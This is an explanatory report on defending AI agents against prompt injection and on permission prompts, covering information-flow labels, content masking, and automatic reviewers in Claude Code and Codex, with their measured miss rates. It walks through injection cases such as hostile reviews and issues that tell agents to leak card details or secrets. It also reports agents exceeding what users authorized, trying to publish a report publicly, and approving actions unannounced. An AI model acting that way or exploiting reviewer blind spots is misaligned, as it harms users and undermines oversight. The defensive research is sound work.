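Origins can be too narrow as well as too broad. A company may use one subdomain for its shop and another for its checkout, which are different origins under the exact definition. SOPGuard would then prompt the user to approve transfers of data that never leaves the company. In another *SPIDES* test, it prompted for approval in all 25 runs, although the transfer was safe. Such prompts can add to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

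Some tasks need so many sites that the limit excludes little. Berschadski suggests using Chrome's agent to sign in to several billing platforms, download the invoices and reconcile them. The agent has to type and click on every platform, so none can be read-only. With ten platforms, the sets would permit 90 routes from one site to another, each connecting two accounts that hold financial records. Splitting the work into ten tasks, each with access to one platform, would close those routes if the agent started each task with an empty history. The user would then have to compare the invoices in an eleventh task that has the files but no access to the platforms.

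## Labelling page content by trust and readership

Limits on sites, requests and named actions restrict actions by what they do and where they go, regardless of what led the agent to propose them. CELLMATE, for example, can allow a comment whether the user asked for it or a stranger's text prompted it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a software project's incoming issues and can read issues, read files and post comments. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a bug report but ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply. The agent has permission to use each tool, so rules that check each action separately would allow every step, and the secrets would appear in a public comment.

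To catch this, the system needs to track where the agent's information came from and who may see it. A data-flow label records both facts and, like SOPGuard's origin labels, stays with the data as the agent uses it. Security researchers have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

### Labels that stay with the data

A data-flow label usually has two parts. Integrity records whether the data is trusted or could contain a stranger's text. Confidentiality records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value for each part. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as:

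T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Here T means trusted, U means untrusted, and ⊔ combines two labels. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this rule to a mailbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet. A reply that draws on both emails may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent must ask before sending it to Marco, which prevents a leak even though nobody attacked the agent.

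Agent developers adopted these labels along with a two-model design. In 2023 Willison proposed the "dual LLM pattern", in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the privileged model writes a program from the user's request, and the system tracks labels while the program runs. FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, stores a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would make the label on the planning model's context stricter. The planning model can then forward three emails by passing the variable's name, without receiving their text.

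With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough by itself. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

Garby and colleagues also show that a system can track labels carefully and still leak information. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL adds the secret label to the variable only when it changes. The designers of FIDES chose not to track what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tools, because they considered a complete ban on such leaks too restrictive.

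### How SPIDES labels a page

CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with known effects, and their policies need a label on whatever a tool returns. A browser provides neither known effects nor labels. The effect of a click depends on where it lands, and a shop's page can show the shop's own text, customers' reviews and the user's account details under one origin.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model pattern by having the planning model write every branch of the plan before any page content can influence it. A hostile page can't add steps to the plan, but a fake button can still lead the agent into a harmful branch. *SPIDES* (October 2026) instead proposes that websites label their own content.

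The user keeps a list of trusted origins, which are sites whose operators the user trusts to label pages honestly. The design assumes that the user has accounts only on these sites. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public, and ignores any labels they provide.

The operator of a trusted site adds two attributes to the page's HTML. One marks an element as trusted if the operator can vouch for it, and as untrusted if, for example, a customer wrote it. The other lists who may receive the content, such as the user or named origins. An unlabelled element inherits its label from the nearest labelled element around it, so a single label can cover a block of reviews. If no surrounding element has a label, SPIDES treats the content as trusted and public.

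The agent works from a text outline of the page, not a screenshot. The software that runs the agent also keeps a label for its whole context, meaning everything the model has received so far. This label starts as trusted and public. Before the software adds an element with integrity *I* and readers *R*, it checks whether

(*I*ctx = Trusted and *I* = Untrusted) or *R*ctx ⊄ *R*

where *I*ctx and *R*ctx are the context's integrity and readers. If the condition holds, revealing the element would make the context untrusted or reduce the set of readers, so the software replaces the element with a variable such as `[var_2]`.

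The agent can type a hidden value into a page without reading it, or have a quarantined model process the value and store the answer in a new variable. It can also reveal the value, but its context then takes on the value's restrictions. The context label can only get stricter, so reading trusted text later doesn't restore trust.

### The conditions for acting without approval

SPIDES checks each action against two policies:

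- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the action's inputs contain untrusted information.
- **Permitted flow:** the site that would receive the data is an allowed reader of the context and of every variable in the action. In notation, *o* ∈ *R*arg ∩ *R*ctx, where *o* is the site's origin and *R*arg is the set of readers that all those variables have in common.

The policy that applies depends on the action:

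| Action | Condition for proceeding without approval |
|---|---|
| Read the page or wait for it to change | None |
| Click, navigate or submit a form on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Click, navigate or submit a form on an untrusted site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Fill in a field without submitting it, on any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Run code in the browser | Always blocked |

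If an action fails its condition, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. Clicks on trusted sites have the stricter condition because the user may be signed in there, and SPIDES can't predict what a particular click will do.

The "or" in the table makes SPIDES more convenient but limits its protection. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, SPIDES treats any disclosure as intentional. An agent that had read only trusted text could therefore put a medical record into the wrong site's form by mistake, and SPIDES wouldn't prompt the user. Costa and colleagues note that requiring both conditions gives a stronger guarantee. That rule would catch this mistake, but it would also prompt the user about more transfers they wanted.

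### One purchase

The *SPIDES* paper illustrates the labels with a shop page that contains a price, a hostile review and a saved card:

| Element | Integrity | Readers | What the agent receives at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Latest review, with an instruction to email an attacker | Untrusted | Everyone | `[var_2]` |
| Saved card ending 4471 | Trusted | The user and shop.com | `[var_3]` |

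Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the Aurora Buds if they cost less than £80. The agent reads the price and clicks the Buy button. Its context contains only trusted text, so the click goes through without approval. The agent never receives the review or the card details.

If the user has several cards and wants to pay with the one ending in 4471, the agent must reveal `var_3` to check. This reduces the context's readers to the user and shop.com. The context is still trusted, though, so the agent can click Buy without asking.

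Suppose the user wants the earbuds only if the latest review is favourable. A quarantined model can read the review and answer yes or no, but the answer goes into a new variable that is also untrusted. The agent has to reveal that variable to decide whether to buy, which makes its context untrusted, so it needs approval to click Buy. SPIDES requires this approval even if the review is genuine, because hostile text could have produced the same "yes".

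If the agent reveals the review itself, it might follow the instruction and try to enter the card details on an attacker's site. Both conditions then fail, because the context is untrusted and the attacker's site isn't one of the card's allowed readers. The user would see a request to send card details to a site unrelated to the purchase.

### Masking without tracking readers

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) describes a simpler design that labels only trust. It replaces every untrusted part of a page with a placeholder. When the agent needs information from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the answer's type: yes or no, a number, a date, or one of up to ten options. None of these types allows a sentence, so an injected instruction can't reach the agent as text.

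Nikolić and colleagues first tested the design on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required untrusted content. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Masking made around 15% of tasks cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to read.

The researchers then added labels to GitLab by hand and tried 41 tasks there. Models marked four as unsolvable because the answer was free text, such as the names of the top contributors. Letting the quarantined model return text the user had approved restored the completion rate to its level without masking.

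The researchers also tested stronger versions of WASP's 12 GitLab attacks. The attack success rate was 17% without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and zero with masking. When they wrongly labelled one element as trusted, the issue description that contained the attack, the rate with masking rose to 6%, close to the 8% with only the warning.

Restricting the type of answer the quarantined model can give keeps out instructions but not false information. Suppose an agent has to invite a colleague to a particular project but cannot see the project names. It asks the quarantined model about each name until the answer is "yes". If a hostile name produces a false "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the attacker's project. In SPIDES, acting on that answer would make the context untrusted, so the invitation would need approval.

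### The MicroNet test

To compare these defences, the SPIDES team built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites (470 pages), including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The team labelled the page elements itself. The user trusts 16 of the sites. Of the 56 ordinary tasks, 22 require moving data between sites, and 15 require the agent to base its actions on untrusted or private data.

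MicroNet also has 56 attacks. Half are meant to make the agent take an unauthorized action, and half are meant to leak private data. The hostile content appears on attackers' own sites, in posts by other users on trusted sites, or in frames such as advertisements. It contains instructions in 50 of the attacks, and in the other six it gives a false version of information that the agent needs for its task.

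The researchers assumed that an attacker controls whatever a model produces after receiving untrusted content. So in the 50 instruction attacks, the test software replaced the agent's next actions with the attacker's as soon as the instruction reached the main model. They couldn't do this for the six attacks with false information because they couldn't predict which questions the agent would ask. Those six were a less severe test because the models' responses were left unchanged.

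They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The table gives the lowest and highest average for any model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% to 95.7% | 58.2% to 91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58.2% to 93.2% |
| Untrusted content masking | 4.6% to 6.8% | 42.9% to 67.5% |
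| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

SOPGuard, which asks before data moves from one origin to another, did badly partly because half the attacks attempted unauthorized actions, which it wasn't designed to stop. Masking blocked all 50 instruction attacks, but between 43.3% and 63.3% of the false-information attacks succeeded. A version of masking that hides the quarantined model's answers from the agent blocked every attack, as SPIDES did, but completed fewer tasks with every model.

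With the GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5, SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. With the two Claude Opus models it completed more, slightly with one and considerably with the other. Their provider's safety filters blocked some responses about documents containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding the documents from the main model.

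SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, while SOPGuard required 0.22. SOPGuard required fewer partly because it allows many dangerous actions without approval. When the researchers set every defence to require enough approvals to give the same guarantees, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with only a few approvals. Its computation cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

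SPIDES's result of zero successful attacks follows from its design, as long as the labels are correct, the software enforces the policies and the user never approves a harmful request. The test guaranteed the last condition by simulating an ideal user who rejected every request that an attacker had influenced. In the attacks with false information, another model judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. The result is therefore good evidence that none of the 56 attacks got past the policies without triggering a request for the user's approval, but real people sometimes approve requests they should refuse.

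The same team also designed the sites, labels, tasks and attacks. Real pages change often and have many more elements that someone could mislabel.

### Readers on the same site

SPIDES identifies readers by origin, so it can't distinguish a private message from a public profile on the same social network. In the recovery-email attack that SOPGuard missed, the permitted-flow condition allowed the agent to type the address into the public profile. SPIDES still prevented the disclosure in all 25 runs because the agent had to click "Save changes" to publish the change, and that click failed the trusted-action condition.

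This protection depends on the Save button, because SPIDES assumes that filling in a field has no consequences until the agent submits it. If the site saved text automatically as the agent typed, the address could become public before SPIDES had a click to block.

### Who would label the pages

The labels don't take much work to write. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover all the untrusted parts of the pages they labelled on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. The *SPIDES* paper compares the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do.

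Until a site labels its content, SPIDES offers little protection there. If a user adds an unlabelled shop to the trusted list, SPIDES treats its customer reviews as trusted, so an injected instruction can reach the agent and influence a purchase without SPIDES asking the user for approval. If the user leaves the shop off the list, SPIDES treats the user's account details there as public. A hijacked agent could then click Buy without approval, because SPIDES lets public data flow anywhere. The design rules this out only by assuming that the user has no account on an unlisted site.

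Microsoft made a similar choice when it added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Unlabelled tools count as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat them as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more work until someone labels them.

Some sites would also have reasons to label dishonestly. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) contains the minutes of a discussion at W3C, the web's main standards body. A developer for a publisher that doesn't want automated visitors said the publisher would want to mark all its content as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant suggested that a shop could mark its real price as unsafe and show agents a higher one. SPIDES ignores labels from unlisted sites, but it has no defence against a listed site that deliberately mislabels its content.

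Labels for tools are more developed than labels for pages. Google Chrome advises sites that offer WebMCP tools to consider adding a hint to any tool that returns text from users or outside sources, though the hint only signals to the agent that it should be careful. Microsoft worked with GitHub on an experimental option in GitHub's tool server that labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. A common format would let agents use labels from many servers. GitHub and OpenAI wrote a proposal for one in the Model Context Protocol, but it was still a draft in March 2026.

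Another option is to work out the labels without the site's help. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from pages and had a model identify the untrusted parts from the remaining structure. It missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has a model decide whether the task needs each button or link. The model receives only the user's task, the button or link and the page elements that enclose it, so hostile text elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A second check looks for headings such as "Reviews" that show where untrusted text begins. About 0.1% of a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from over 1,500 popular sites could have influenced the labels despite both checks.

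In tests, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. It limits the agent to actions that the task requires, so a fake review can still influence which product the agent buys.

### When too much becomes untrusted

Labels that only get stricter can eventually block most of an agent's useful work, a problem known as label creep. With FIDES in Microsoft's framework, once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue.

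Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in systems where several agents share a task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Spreading the work over more agents reduced that share, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

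More precise labels could also help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests recording how much information a model's output carries from each source instead of giving the output every label in the context. Measuring this is difficult because a model processes text from all its sources together.

An agent can also avoid some restrictions by planning ahead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the planning model the policies and its current label, so it can predict which actions will need approval. For example, an agent that has to post an announcement and summarise strangers' comments could post first, while its context is still trusted.

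When the agent can't avoid untrusted data, the same design lets it ask the user to endorse the data, or accept it as safe to use. The context then stays trusted, so one answer can replace several later approvals. For private data, the design asks about each action instead, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. In the shop example, endorsing the review would let the agent buy the earbuds without asking again, but safety would depend on the user noticing the hostile instruction in the review before endorsing it.

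## Deciding when to ask a person or a reviewing model

A permission rule can allow an action, deny it, or ask. Asking holds the action until a person or a reviewing model approves or rejects it. This suits actions that are right for some tasks and wrong for others, such as deleting a branch of a software project, because always allowing or always denying them would sometimes be wrong. But an "ask" rule prevents a wrong action only if the person or model rejects it.

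When several rules match one action, the strictest normally applies. In Yan's program, deny overrides ask, ask overrides allow, and the program asks if no rule matches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules and explicit ask rules first. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules still block or prompt when an automatic reviewer handles everything else.

Yan's user study shows that the value of asking depends heavily on how people answer. Among participants who set their own rules, the assistant took 148 actions beyond the task. Participants' "allow" rules let 15 of them run, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Others are harder to explain. The assistant made 56 requests for actions that the same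 participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

### What a request has to show

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. In one project, this deletes only files that the computer can rebuild. In another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the text of the command is identical in both cases. A person who sees only the command can't make an informed decision about whether to approve it.

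A useful request describes what the action would change, where, who would receive any data, and whether anyone could undo it. People say they care about these things too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 81% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. Two thirds were less willing if the request didn't fit the task.

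Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, if a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent might look for another command that does the same. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of answering.

### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

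Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. People often cite such numbers as evidence of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 3 of every 100 proposed commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who rejects three at random. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A comparison from Anthropic is somewhat more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command, so part of the difference may have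 nothing to do with attention.

To tell whether people review requests carefully, researchers need to know how they answer requests that they should refuse. Surveys can show this only in part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid research panel, and discarded about two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, careless or suspect. Of the respondents, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 64 of these 105 (61%) said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

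The 61% may sound worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved even one kind of action without a close look. Across all respondents, 36% often approved access to the internet or connected tools this way, and 21% often approved reading secrets. Quickly approving a network request may be sensible in an isolated test environment. The survey relies on self-reported habits and can't show whether respondents approved anything harmful.

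In the same study, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at requests, so prompts may receive the least scrutiny where people delegate the most. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This could be because heavy users hear of more incidents and answer more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review.

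### A controlled test

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Nothing harmful ran if they approved the prompt.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused their command. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed, so also stopping every command they refused would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

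Fatigue explains some of this failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. SPIDES averages 1.84 approvals per completed task, so it would take about 27 tasks to produce 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone would not make people good at answering them.

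The experiment probably overstates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no project or data to lose, and each encountered only one dangerous command. Anthropic also designed the test and had a product to promote. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with how people describe their own habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer).

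A smaller laboratory study suggests why people misjudge how careful they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but they often missed faults with no visible sign and remained highly confident. The study covered finished code, not permission prompts, but a dangerous command in a prompt also has no failed test to reveal it.

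### Asking less often

One remedy is to stop asking about actions that can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands run without approval inside the sandbox, and the agent asks the user only when it tries to go outside it. The figure comes from one company whose staff know the product well. It doesn't measure whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully, though those prompts were more likely to matter.

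Asking too often also drives users to remove the limits. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Many users had also allowed every command that starts a Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything. A looser rule protects users more if it keeps them from switching off the check.

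### Claude Code's auto mode

The other remedy is to send the questions to a model. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and according to Anthropic recent versions start in it unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Each proposed action goes through up to three steps:

1. Tools that only read pass automatically, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow allow rules. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one for all Python programs.
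2. Edits to files in the project folder also pass, because version control lets the user review them later.
3. A second model, called the classifier, judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic explains that auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile text. Chrome's critic works without the page's content for a similar reason. If a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords somewhere, the classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the post as something the user didn't request. Removing this text also deprives the classifier of useful context. When the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell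 whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would actually do, including the contents of any script the agent wrote beforehand. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review, and disturbing other people's work. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. The standard for authorization is strict, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

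A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
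| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is "overeager" when the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

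A classifier that works from text can't detect harm hidden in a program that a command starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, CAPER, the rate fell to 6.9%. CAPER runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, with the network off, and records the effects. A reviewing model gets a short report of those effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The test used another company's model as auto mode's classifier, so the results reflect the design more than Anthropic's product.

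CAPER's method wouldn't help with most actions on external systems. It can undo a deleted file in its own copy, but it can't try out a payment or an email and then take it back.

### Codex's automatic review

OpenAI's Codex relies on its sandbox to limit most actions, and sends its automatic reviewer only those that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists these as commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites in Codex's browser, and tool calls for which hints or settings require approval. Requests for Codex to control a desktop app still go to the user.

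*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the agent would have had to ask a person about all 720.

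The reviewer assigns each request a level of risk:

| Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Proceeds if the policy allows it |
| High | Proceeds only with enough authorization from the user and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | Denied |

According to OpenAI's security guide, Codex refuses an action if it can't prepare the review, run it or read the reviewer's answer. A timeout also stops the action, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can override a denial for one exact action, but the retry goes through review again, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

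Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer receives relevant tool results and can look up missing facts. This lets it check where "job abc123" came from, but also exposes it to hostile text in tool results. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees. In their evaluations, it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data.

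An outside test gives some idea of how much protection a reviewing model adds. At Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic published the results. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the test could show little about how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI has updated its reviewer since the test.

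### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose 1,000 proposed actions reach a reviewer and 10 of them, or 1%, are harmful. The 1% is an assumption, although OpenAI's reviewer denied about that share of requests in its snapshot. For *N* actions with a harmful share *h*, a miss rate *m* and a wrong-block rate *w*, the expected errors are:

harmful actions missed = *N* × *h* × *m*

harmless actions blocked = *N* × (1 − *h*) × *w*

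With the rates for overeager actions, this gives:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 84 |
| Codex | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Testers in Anthropic's experiment | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |

The table shows that a more cautious system can block many more harmless actions. Claude Code's first stage alone would stop one more harmful action than the full system, but it would block 80 more harmless ones. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each company used its own test cases. The figure for harmless actions blocked by Codex is also based on the assumption that users were right about every request they had approved.

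The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of actions are harmful. With 10 harmful actions in 1,000, about two thirds of Claude Code's blocks are correct. With one in 1,000, it would still block four harmless actions, so about one block in six would be correct. A user who learns that most blocks are mistakes may start overriding them without much thought, which would bring back approval fatigue.

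### A reviewer or a fixed limit

A reviewing model's main advantage over a person is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands in long sessions as in short ones. A reviewing model can also stop actions that nobody thought to forbid. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewing model blocked the attempt, which a list of allowed domains might well have let through.

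Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The argument for a fixed limit is that a reviewer misses some harmful actions. If it misses 17% of them and the misses are independent, the chance of stopping all 10 harmful actions in the example is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. An attacker can also keep trying, although the caps on denials limit the number of attempts. A credential without permission to delete would stop every harmful deletion, but it would also stop deletions the user wanted, which a reviewer can allow.

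Some actions never reach a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless. Even auto mode's "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the company, are only stricter instructions to the classifier, so they work only if it recognizes the action.

The choice between a person and a reviewing model depends on how much damage a single miss could do, as with instructions to the agent itself. OpenAI advises users who face too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first so that routine work no longer needs approval, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

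Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests that this will work only if requests for review are rare and describe the effect as well as the command. Users also need to know whether they or a model will answer each request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found in its walkthroughs that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". It created an email draft this way, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

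## Checking that the limits hold

Researchers discovered the Claude chatbot's unannounced approvals by testing the "Needs approval" setting instead of relying on its name. An allowlist or a read-only token can also look right in the settings and still stop nothing, because another setting overrides it or some traffic takes a different route. An operator therefore has to test the limits before use and keep checking them afterwards.

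### Requests that should fail

The simplest test sends requests that the policy forbids and confirms that nothing happens. It doesn't need a model, since a short script can send the requests along the same route as the agent. Suppose the grant is again to read one project's issues and post one comment:

| Test request | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Post the permitted comment | Accepted | The refusals below may only reflect a broken connection |
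| Post a second comment | Refused | Nothing counts earlier calls |
| Comment on another project | Refused | The rule covers the action but not the resource |
| Contact an unlisted host from a program outside the browser | Refused | Some traffic bypasses the check |
| Call a new tool that nobody has reviewed | Refused | Unknown actions pass by default |
| Read an issue after the user withdraws the grant | Refused | The old token still works |

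The tester has to check the project itself as well as the error message, because a request can time out after the site has acted on it. It also helps to know which layer blocked the request. If the credential blocks a deletion, the proxy's rule against deletions may never have worked, and nobody will notice until someone issues a broader credential. Testers can find such broken rules by switching off one layer at a time on a test account.

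Sending one request to an unlisted host would reveal a Codex setup where the user has turned on network access but forgotten the proxy. The tests need repeating whenever the agent's software, its tools or the site changes.

### Assuming an attacker controls the agent

Refusal tests cover only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. A more demanding test is to assume that an attacker controls the agent completely and then check what the limits still allow. Meng and colleagues made that assumption when they replaced the agent with scripts.

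With the issue-tracker grant, an attacker who controlled the agent could read every issue in the project, including confidential ones, and publish one comment containing any of that text. An operator who finds this unacceptable can withhold the confidential issues or require approval for the comment. This analysis identifies possible harms without estimating how often they would occur, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists hostile text.

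The list can still be incomplete if the tester doesn't know what each permitted address can do. Claude Cowork, for example, leaked a user's files through Anthropic servers it was permitted to reach.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Most published tests measure the attack success rate instead. A low rate can make an agent look safer than it is, as WASP, the benchmark from which Meng and colleagues took their GitLab attacks, shows. WASP has 21 attacker goals on two simulated sites, a code host and a discussion forum, and its attacks are fixed texts. In Meng and colleagues' runs, the success rate stayed below 17% even with no added defence.

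A low rate of completed attacks can make agents look safer than they are. Evtimov and colleagues, who released the WASP benchmark in 2025, found that agents started to follow hostile instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to complete the attack. They called this "security by incompetence". A more capable model might be better at resisting such instructions, or it might be better at carrying them out.

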